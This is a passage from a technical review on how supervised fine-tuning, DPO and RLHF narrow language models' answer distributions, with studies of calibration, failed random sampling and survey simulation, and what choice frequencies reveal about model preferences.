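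At the optimum, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that the rewards imply. When $\beta$ is 1, the rewards imply exactly the annotators' split. If the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 for $y_1$ and 70% of annotators prefer $y_2$, the tuned odds are $99\times 3/7$, or about 42 to 1 for $y_1$, so the tuned model gives the less popular answer 98% of the time. In the limit where the reference probability is 0 or 1, no finite reward can change the result. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and describe it as the loss of minority opinions, but the answer that is lost is the one to which the reference model gave low probability, which in this example is the majority's choice.

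They had Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, write two responses to each prompt, then compared the responses' probabilities. One response's share of the pair's combined probability was usually close to 0 or 1 under the reference model, while the reward model's shares were spread across the range. They suspect that differences in length cause this. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length, and responses of different lengths can have vastly different probabilities. In a forced choice, both answers are one token long, so length can't be the cause. Preference collapse is therefore a better explanation for similar essays than for a model answering A a hundred times in a row, unless supervised fine-tuning has already made the reference model strongly favor one letter.

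Xiao and colleagues derived the training objective that would reproduce the annotators' shares exactly. It replaces the usual penalty for departing from the reference model with a reward for entropy. When they applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, the model stopped producing fluent text. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text's words are and is low for fluent prose, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. A version that kept the reference model for improbable text brought both models closer to the reward model's shares than standard RLHF did, but did not fully match them. The penalty's bias is hard to remove because the penalty also helps keep text fluent.

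### Whether the reward or the penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and says the penalty only counteracts it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, on the grounds that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero.

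The proof is correct, but it shows only that an answer's probability stays above zero, and an answer with a probability of one in a million will rarely appear in a count of sampled answers. On the main disagreement, the algebra favours the account that attributes the concentration to the reward. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so a mixture of answers can never have a higher average score than its best member. Xiao and colleagues point out that, without the penalty, the optimum is to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if annotators preferred it by only 51 to 49.

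The KL penalty is also small on a question with two answers. Moving from an even split to complete certainty adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 is a penalty of 0.07 units of reward. If annotators split 80–20, becoming certain of the majority's answer raises the expected reward by 0.69 units, ten times the penalty.

Slocum and colleagues' narrower criticism, that $\beta$ controls two things at once, holds up. The KL divergence contains an entropy term, which favours variety, and a term that ties the model to the reference. Developers who raise $\beta$ to 1 to preserve variety therefore also hold the model close to its untuned behaviour. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own coefficient, $\alpha$, which changes the optimum to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 then preserves the annotators' odds, apart from the reference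 model's weight. In practice, they got the best results from values between 1 and the standard setting, because quality fell as variety rose.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) analyses the model that perfect optimisation would produce, so imperfect optimisation can't explain the collapse it finds. In one example, two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and the KL penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.001, a value the paper describes as common. After training, the higher-reward answer is $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR says that the objective produces the collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

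In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The correct answers then keep the same odds relative to one another as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model favoured one correct method over another by 20 to 1, the trained model does too. Training removes the wrong answers but doesn't sharpen the preference among the correct ones. *SAGE* (2026) describes a practical drawback, which is that training neglects rare but correct lines of reasoning because it amplifies them only in proportion to how common they already were.

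Reinforcement learning can produce a mixture of answers if developers design the reward for it. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model finds unlikely, enough to make all the good answers equally probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the answer's current probability. *MaD-RL* (2026) sets a target distribution and rewards the model for matching it, using the frequencies of the model's sampled answers during training.

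Developers often don't want a model's answers to vary in proportion to its probabilities. If a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, most users would rather read "probably" every time than "yes" in four conversations and "no" in the fifth. A tuned model that gives every user the same answer may be doing what its developers intended, and the fact that it gives that answer 100% of the time is then little evidence of how close the alternatives were.

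### Narrow demonstrations and typical text

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the demonstrations, with no $\beta$ and without raising probabilities to a power. The best prediction matches the frequencies in the demonstrations, so if 80% of them choose A in some situation, the ideal model gives A a probability of 80%.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers when the demonstrations are alike. Developers often make them alike by keeping only the highest-rated examples or having one or two other models write them all. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, explain that a model learning accurately from demonstrations with little variety will give answers with little variety. The model's confidence in its answers then reflects how uniform the demonstrations were.

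Annotators' tastes can add to the sharpening during preference tuning. Suppose that, other things being equal, they slightly prefer familiar phrasing, so that the reward includes a term $a\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. In the formula, this term multiplies every log-probability gap in the reference model by $1+a/\beta$. With $a$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, every gap doubles. This requires only a tiny preference, since at $a=0.1$, when one answer is 2.7 times as likely as another under the reference model, 52.5% of annotators prefer it.

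### When tuning works like a lower temperature

If post-training doubles every gap between the answers' log-probabilities, it has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, so a researcher could undo it by sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 2. More generally, if the reward differences are proportional to the existing gaps, the tuned model has the reference model's preferences with less noise, and a single temperature correction recovers the original percentages.

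When rewards depend on content, the tuned model's preference gaps are generally no longer proportional to the reference model's. Suppose the reference model favours A by 1 nat on each of three questions, and tuning adds 1.5 nats to the first gap, leaves the second unchanged, and subtracts 3 nats from the third. The gaps become 2.5, 1 and −2. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 restores the first gap to 1, but it shrinks the second to 0.4 and leaves the third reversed at −0.8. Temperature never changes which answer is most likely in a single-token choice, so no setting can restore a preference that tuning has reversed.

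Without the reference model, researchers can't use preferences to test directly which of these happens in real models, because nobody knows what the right percentage for a kayak would be. They have tested it on questions with known answers instead.

### What calibration shows

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Base models tend to be well calibrated. If post-training multiplied all the gaps between their logits by the same factor, dividing the logits by that factor should restore calibration.

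*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that its largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but the same kind of model looked badly overconfident after RLHF. Raising the temperature largely repaired the calibration on three separate evaluations, and the same temperature, 2.5, worked for all of them. Multiplying a gap of 1 nat between the log-probabilities of two answers by 2.5 raises the likelier answer's probability from 73% to 92%, which gives an idea of the size of the distortion. The paper adds that in an earlier test of gender bias, RLHF models also scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

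It presents this as a quick experiment and warns that heavier reinforcement learning could distort calibration in ways that no temperature would fix. The method is also limited because calibration averages over many questions, so it can look right even if some gaps grew fivefold, others did not change and a few reversed. The finding is therefore evidence for a common factor on average, but much weaker evidence about any one question.

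OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also showed that post-training harmed calibration. Later work on chat models found that a single temperature often wasn't enough to correct this. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the confidences GPT-4 stated in words were better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers fitted the best single temperature to those probabilities. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. If post-training had widened all the gaps between logits by the same factor, separate temperatures would have helped little.

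Studies that compare training stages mostly point to preference tuning as the source of overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO on top. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the training loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but not in DPO. It also found base models well calibrated at every size, including those below a billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the overconfidence of large chat models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found DPO the worst calibrated of the methods it compared, and improved calibration with further fine-tuning.

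Much of the calibration lost in post-training seems to be recoverable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used base models as a guide for correcting the confidence of post-trained models, without an answer key. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The method cut this error from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, with a small Gemma model as the guide, and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

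Given these results, it is risky to estimate a base model's preference percentages from a tuned model's by applying a correction factor measured on factual questions. Raters mostly reward the factual answer to which the base model already gave the highest probability, so tuning mostly widens the existing gaps between the answers' probabilities. But on a question about values, developers may have deliberately trained against the base model's answer.

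### Blaming RLHF

For a while, many people thought RLHF caused models to collapse onto one answer, largely because of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had not been trained with RLHF. In 2022, users noticed that the model was repetitive. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the older model davinci spread its probability widely, with a slight peak at 42. For text-davinci-002, the most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from 10% to 70%. When asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no simple answer. People who knew that OpenAI had published a paper on RLHF assumed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with it.

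According to OpenAI's documentation from late November 2022, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on samples from its models that had been rated 7 out of 7, the top score. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The observations about text-davinci-002 are still valid, but they are evidence about supervised fine-tuning on selected text, not about reinforcement learning.

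Researchers compared the new RLHF model, text-davinci-003, with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 on four prompts asking for random numbers. They used code-davinci-002 as the baseline because OpenAI had made the other two models from it, not from the original davinci. The base model did not consistently have the highest next-token entropy, and the RLHF model did not show the fixation on 97. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, might be keeping the model's entropy close to the base model's.

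That explanation is weak for questions with few possible answers, because the penalty for being certain between two options is small. Four prompts are also weak evidence for a general claim, and OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only some of the tokens. Users of text-davinci-003 complained that its poems all sounded the same, a kind of repetition that next-token entropy can easily miss. For example, an earlier OpenAI model that was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment brought every story to a wedding party, and it could do so while varying its words freely.

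The comparison shows that both RLHF and supervised fine-tuning can concentrate a model's probability on one answer. It doesn't show how much each stage contributes, because OpenAI never released matching checkpoints from one training run.

### Which stage removes the most variety

The open OLMo 3 family includes a checkpoint from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through all three stages of post-training, with different data. A third line, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model.

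Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested values. The main measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of answers, after each answer is converted into a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers first removed the reasoning from the Think models' output, so the measure covers only final answers.

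| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are given in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both model lines that used it. DPO removed a good deal in Instruct but hardly any in Think, where little remained.

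Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all of the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples for Think, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. They conclude that the make-up of the training data determines when and how sharply a model loses variety. The design supports only their weaker claim that the losses vary with the data, because no run changed the data alone. Instruct's fine-tuning, for example, started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its −38 is what remained after training on the broader data reversed part of an earlier loss.

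On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, more than its average loss across all tasks. Turning off its reasoning did not restore the variety on PRISM or on almost any other task, which suggests that the narrowing comes from the model's weights rather than from the reasoning it writes before answering. Some of the loss on other tasks came from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, between 57% and 64% of the narrowing in mathematics remained, but less than 10% remained on one of the coding tests. Questions about preference have no wrong answers, so fewer mistakes can't explain the loss of variety there.

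RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because those models had also changed less. On a test of school mathematics, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think. Training that changes a model's answers very little will not narrow them much. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same test.

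The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, those settings remove any answer to a two-option question that has a probability below about 15% at temperature 1. They remove more answers from a tuned model whose alternatives have already become unlikely than from a base model whose answers are spread out. Some of the variety that appears lost in the table may therefore still be there at temperature 1.

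## Models that give one answer when asked for a mixture

A hundred identical answers are weaker evidence of a firm preference if models also repeat themselves when they have nothing to prefer. Researchers can check this by asking a model for a random mixture, such as A in 70% of calls and B in 30%. Neither letter stands for anything of value, and the prompt states how often each should appear.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a large set of such tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They were interested in silicon sampling, which uses a language model in place of survey respondents. The researcher describes a person to the model, records its answer to a question, and repeats this for many descriptions. Treating the results as a poll assumes that each response is a random draw from the answers that people fitting the description would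 give.

### Asking for 70–30

Jang and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 with top-p turned off, and made 200 calls for each request. When they asked GPT-4o to always answer 5, it did so in every call. When they asked it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls.

The model also answered A 200 times when the prompt gave no percentages, which looks like position bias. But when the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200 calls. The instruction affected the answer, but only by determining which letter the model gave every time.

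Requests for other mixtures failed in the same way. Asked to answer 1 in half the calls, 5 in the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o answered 1 every time, which followed the ban but not the even split. When the request was for three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, the first option made up 98% of the answers.

A request for a 70–30 mixture arguably has a best single answer. A forecaster who may say only "rain" or "dry" will be right most often by saying "rain" on every day with a 70% chance of rain. A model trained to give the best single answer might likewise always give the 70% answer. That explanation doesn't work when every answer is supposed to be equally likely.

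### Random numbers and coins

Jang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o for uniform random picks, with no people or percentages in the prompt.

| Request | Most common answer | Its share of 200 calls | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

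Answers to a request for a random decimal between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Uniform draws would have a standard deviation of 0.29.

When GPT-4o was told not to pick its most common number, it mostly switched to one other number. It chose 37 in 52% of calls when 42 was banned, and 3 in 71% when 7 was banned. Its choices were more spread out for letters. When G was banned, it used 22 of the remaining 25 letters, and the most common, K, came up in only 16% of calls.

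Other models had different most common answers between 1 and 100, and some repeated theirs much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89%, and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 1 in only 33%. GPT-5.4's answers varied the most. Its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls, and it gave 59 different numbers, while a perfect random generator would give about 87.

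GPT-5.4 also came fairly close on the 70–30 request, giving its more common answer 77% of the time. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave the same letter in at least 99% of calls. Jang and colleagues describe the failure as a collapse to a single output, which is accurate for GPT-4o and Claude on most of these requests but too strong for GPT-5.4.

Jang and colleagues found that explaining the problem to GPT-4o did little to help it match a requested mixture. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the observed mixture to match the requested one. A perfect match scores 0, and answering A every time scores 0.3 when the request is for 70% A and 30% B. Across five requests, GPT-4o averaged 0.52 with a plain prompt. The researchers then tried telling it how biased its earlier answers had been, naming the bias and asking it to compensate,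 or showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. The average stayed at 0.43 or higher with every prompt that asked for one draw per call.

In one version, GPT-4o had to write out a standard method for making random choices. For the 70–30 request, the method is to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it is below 0.7 and B otherwise. In 200 attempts, the numbers it wrote down ranged from 0.23 to 0.65. It applied the rule correctly every time, so it always answered A. On a request with five uneven options, it usually ignored its number, and its answer matched the rule in only 20% of attempts.

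### The temperature it would take

On the 70–30 request, the gap between GPT-4o's logits for A and B was 14.75 nats. With no percentages in the prompt, it was 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture more than doubled the gap. A real 70–30 split needs a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Since temperature divides the gap, the temperature that would produce the requested split is

$$T=\frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}\approx 17.4$$

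OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. At that temperature, the effective gap would still be 7.4 nats, and B would appear about once in 1,600 answers.

Removing the limit would create another problem, because high temperatures also raise the probability of every token that isn't an answer. Suppose again that 100,000 other tokens each sit 20 nats below A. At a temperature of 17.4, A and B would have the right relative odds, but only about one call in 22,000 would return either of them. Jang and colleagues did not measure this effect, and the real figure depends on the logits of the other tokens.

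Software that restricts sampling to the two letters avoids that problem, but the researcher still has to choose a different temperature for each request.

| Requested mixture | Gap between GPT-4o's top two answers (nats) | Temperature that would restore their ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50–30–20 | 3.75 | 7 |
| 70–30 | 14.75 | 17 |
| 40–30–15–10–5 | more than 16 | more than 55 |
| 50–50 between 1 and 5 | 9.21 | none |

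No finite temperature can make two unequal probabilities exactly equal. In the other cases, the researcher would need to know the right percentages to find the right temperature, and nobody knows them for a preference.

### What post-training adds

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five requests: an even mixture of the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70–30 split and two uneven mixtures of five options. They also tested OLMo 2, an open model family with a public checkpoint for each stage of training. The table gives the average distance from the requested mixtures.

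| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Calculated from the requests, the average for a model that always gave the most likely answer, or the same answer every time when all were equally likely, would be 0.54. A model that ignored the percentages and chose each option equally often would average 0.18. The post-trained Qwen model therefore did as badly as a model that never varies its answer.

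On average, the base models scored close to what a model would score if it ignored the requested percentages. They followed the percentages somewhat on the 70–30 request, where Mistral's base model missed by only 3 points, but on the uneven five-option mixtures they did little better than choosing every option equally often. The comparison is therefore good evidence that post-training removes spread, but much weaker evidence that base models can sample from a requested distribution. Jang and colleagues also say that the base models were not reliable samplers.

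Post-training made Llama worse on four of the five requests but better on the request for a 70–30 split, the one GPT-4o failed most plainly. Llama's post-trained version missed that split by 2 points, while its base model missed it by 15.

In OLMo 2, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO added about the same amount. In the OLMo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, the relative contributions of those two stages differed between training lines. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so neither study shows what a stage would do on its own. The Mistral result shows that preference tuning isn't necessary for the effect, because Mistral's developers describe that model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning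 without RLHF.

More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the post-trained Qwen and was trained on trillions more tokens by ordinary text prediction. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

The comparison between base and post-trained models has a weakness. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them three worked examples, and the post-trained models got none. To remove that difference, they ran a further experiment that kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned successor's to get the update that training had made, then added a fraction $\alpha$ of it back:

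$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned one. At $\alpha=1.25$, the update is a quarter larger than the one the developers released.

| α | Qwen2.5: distance | Qwen2.5: top answer's probability | OLMo 2: distance | OLMo 2: top answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 59% | 0.236 | 40% |
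| 0.5 | 0.291 | 64% | 0.254 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.459 | 85% | 0.317 | 48% |
| 1.25 | 0.519 | 95% | 0.410 | 55% |

The tuned model was the fully post-trained one for Qwen and the one after supervised fine-tuning for OLMo 2. In both cases, applying more of the update made the answers more concentrated, and this continued past the released model. Since the prompt never changed, the worked examples can't explain the trend. The experiment doesn't show which part of the training data or objective is responsible, and it used only models with 7 billion parameters.

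### Stating the percentages instead of sampling them

A model that can't produce a mixture over many calls can often state the percentages in a single answer, which is called a described distribution. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the probabilities for the five artificial requests, then used ordinary software to draw 200 answers from them. The average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03, about what random variation in the draws would produce on its own.

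To get that result, the model only had to repeat the percentages in the prompt. GPT-4o did equally well when asked for a list of 20 answers in one reply, but it wasn't drawing them at random. The lists were in almost the same order every time, and for the fair coin they mostly alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers shortened the list to one item, GPT-4o failed as badly as it had originally.

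Survey questions are a better test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For silicon sampling, they wrote 100 short descriptions of people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had GPT-4o answer each question once as each person. For the described distribution, they asked GPT-4o once per question what percentage of the population would choose each answer.

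The sampled answers were on average 0.46 away from Pew's results, while the described percentages were 0.22 away. Choosing descriptions that matched the people who had answered each question didn't help the sampled answers, which were then 0.48 away. Describing percentages was also more accurate than sampling answers on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It roughly halved the error for the two Qwen models and cut it by a third for Llama 3.1 8B.

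The researchers repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each to see how much the answers varied for one simulated person. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 of the combinations, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time in 80. A real person might also give the same answer 50 times, so this consistency isn't necessarily a mistake. But people who share those six traits often disagree with each other, and for silicon sampling the repeated answers need to reflect that.

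Jang and colleagues found that even on the 25 questions GPT-4o described worst, its described percentages were closer to Pew's results than its sampled answers were, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49. This suggests that the advantage of describing isn't limited to questions where the model has good information about public opinion. They add that describing might work less well for populations outside the training data, where nobody has survey results to check it against.

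In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found the same gap in older models. In a simple test, they told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The models could state the bias correctly, but the probabilities they gave the heads and tails tokens were far from it. In their main benchmark, models had to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. The questions came from two collections of opinion surveys and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

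| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Described percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| A list of 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities after temperature correction | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |

Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363, and both models' token probabilities did worse than that. Changing the temperature halved GPT-4's error, bringing it well below 0.363, so its token probabilities must have contained real information about the groups' opinions in an exaggerated form. The same correction barely helped Llama. Whether a large gap can be scaled back to something meaningful therefore depends on the model. It also requires access to the token probabilities, which a researcher can rescale beyond an interface's temperature limit.

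### Whose distribution a model describes

These results don't show that researchers should ask a model to state its preferences as percentages. In the survey tests, the percentages are the model's estimates of people's opinions. A pollster can report that 60% of voters support a tax without supporting it herself, and a model can likewise estimate American opinion accurately without revealing what it would choose. In the 70–30 request, the percentages come straight from the prompt, so they don't reflect even a belief about people.

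Some studies nevertheless treat the percentages a model writes as its own opinions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with survey results from 66 countries and defined each model's "opinion distribution" as the percentages it wrote. They chose this method because it had outperformed token probabilities in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. That benchmark measured how well models reproduced the opinions of named human groups, so the method that did best on it may still be a poor way to find out which answer the model itself would give.

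A study of travel choices shows how much the two measurements can differ. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 American destinations, and asked for the probability of each. In a pilot with Llama 3.3 70B, they also asked for a single destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, 300 times at each of two temperatures.

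At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 answers were Chicago O'Hare. At 1.0, 97% of answers were O'Hare and 3% were Midway, Chicago's other large airport. When the model described a distribution instead, it spread the probability over about 35 destinations at both temperatures, and the top five accounted for only about half of it.

The unanimous result at temperature 0.2 adds almost nothing to the result at 1.0. A 97–3 split is a gap of about 3.5 nats, and dividing by 0.2 raises it to about 17. If the airport codes behave like single-token answers, the temperature formula predicts 300 identical answers at 0.2. The concentration at 1.0 still needs explaining. One explanation is that the two questions have different correct answers. If O'Hare is the most common destination from Indianapolis, it is the best single guess every time, even if most travellers go somewhere else.

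Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers, so nobody can tell which measurement was closer to the truth. The distributions the models described can't all be accurate, though, because they differed greatly. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the 20 travellers tested. Each model's top choices were stable from one call to the next, so repeating the question to one model wouldn't have revealed the disagreement.

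### Models with too much spread

Post-trained models don't always vary less than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two independent answers to the same question agree, and divides the model's rate by the human rate. If people split 70–30, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, so a model that always gave the same answer would have a ratio of about 1.7. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's.

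They tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers varied too little. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. The researchers also compared the structure of computer programs written by the same models. Both Gemma models again varied too little, but both Qwen models varied more than human programmers. Qwen3.5-4B therefore varied too little on surveys and too much on code, so a single figure wouldn't describe how much post-training has narrowed its answers.

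A ratio near 1 means only that the model's answers vary about as much as people's do. A model that split its answers 30–70 where people split 70–30 would score exactly 1.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on answers from real survey respondents. After about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio on every survey was within 10% of 1. Fewer examples could make a model worse on this measure. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. The final results fit the earlier point that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the frequencies in its demonstrations. Developers who wanted human-like variety instead of concentrated answers on such questions could therefore train for it.

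Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) also looked at safety training in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. They gave three open models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 survey questions and had the models predict each voter's answers to 14 others. They then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio below 1 means the predictions varied too little. The ratio averaged 0.85 for GPT-OSS 120B, 0.84 for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.67 for Gemma 3 27B. But on a question about whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the predictions from GPT-OSS and Qwen varied too much, with ratios of 1.24 and 1.12.

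They then repeated the test with versions of the models whose internal signal for refusals had been disabled. Spread rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in GPT-OSS but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma. If safety training were the main cause of narrow answers, removing its effects should have widened them in all three. But disabling refusals leaves the rest of post-training in place, so the result doesn't conflict with the comparisons between base and post-trained models.

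Ku and colleagues measured spread across voters, not across repeated answers to one prompt. Their prompts also included the percentage of the population that gave each answer, which may have encouraged variety. A conventional statistical model that they trained on the same survey scored 0.72, lower than two of the language models. Best guesses vary less than the things they predict, so some narrowing would occur even without a language model.

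### Whether failed randomising bears on preferences

None of the artificial requests involved a choice between things of value, such as $10,000 and a car, so it's unclear whether the results apply to such choices. But they do show that a model can produce unanimous answers and a gap of 14 nats without having a strong preference. GPT-4o produced both when the only reason to favour A was an instruction that it should come up 70% of the time.

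A unanimous answer is weaker evidence of a strong preference the more often models answer unanimously without one. Suppose a preference is equally likely to be strong or weak, and strong preferences always produce unanimous answers. If weak preferences also produce them 57% of the time, the rate for GPT-4o's simulated people, a unanimous answer raises the probability that the preference is strong from 50% to only 64%. If weak preferences produce them 94% of the time, the probability rises to only about 52%. Nobody has measured this rate for choices between valued options, and it probably differs between models as much as the favourite numbers did.

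A model that can't randomise may still have preferences. In a forced choice, a model can reasonably pick the option it slightly prefers every time, just as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee can always choose tea. But a model that answers A every time when asked for a 70–30 mixture has failed to follow the instruction. Even then, when the researchers swapped the percentages, all the answers moved to the other letter, so they still showed which option had the higher percentage in the prompt, but not how much higher.

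Presenting the options in both orders is the usual way to control for position bias, but it wouldn't catch a habit like answering 42, which depends on the content of the answer. If GPT-4o had to choose between 42 and other numbers in both orders, it might well choose 42 each time. It might also choose 37 over most of the rest, and a random utility model would then fit the choices with a consistent ranking of numbers. On a purely behavioural definition, that ranking would be a preference. Anyone who thinks a preference requires the model to value the outcome would need other evidence, such as whether the model gives something up to get 42.

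The opinion questions are the closest of these tests to real preference questions, and Jang and colleagues found that many of the fixed answers to them depended on the prompt. When they randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the description of the person appeared, the average entropy of a simulated person's answers rose from 0.15 to 0.56 nats, out of a possible 1.61. Changes to spacing, punctuation and introductory words had almost no effect, and raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.07 nats.

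The extra variation brought the sampled answers closer to Pew's results, reducing the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also made the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans more like the real ones. GPT-4o's answers were therefore less settled than they had seemed when it gave the same answer fifty times to one version of a question.

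## Why choice frequencies do not fix the strength of a preference

Varying the wording of a question made GPT-4o's answers less uniform, but rewording cannot make the resulting percentages measure the strength of a preference. How often a model picks an option depends on how much more it values that option and on how strongly that difference affects its choices. Choice data determine only the product of these two quantities. Economists faced the same problem with human choices decades ago, and their methods help show what researchers can still measure.

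### Value times scale

In the logistic version of a random utility model, each option has a value $V$, and a scale parameter $\kappa$ sets how steeply the choice probability rises with a difference in value. At temperature 1,

$$P(x \succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(V_x-V_y)}}$$

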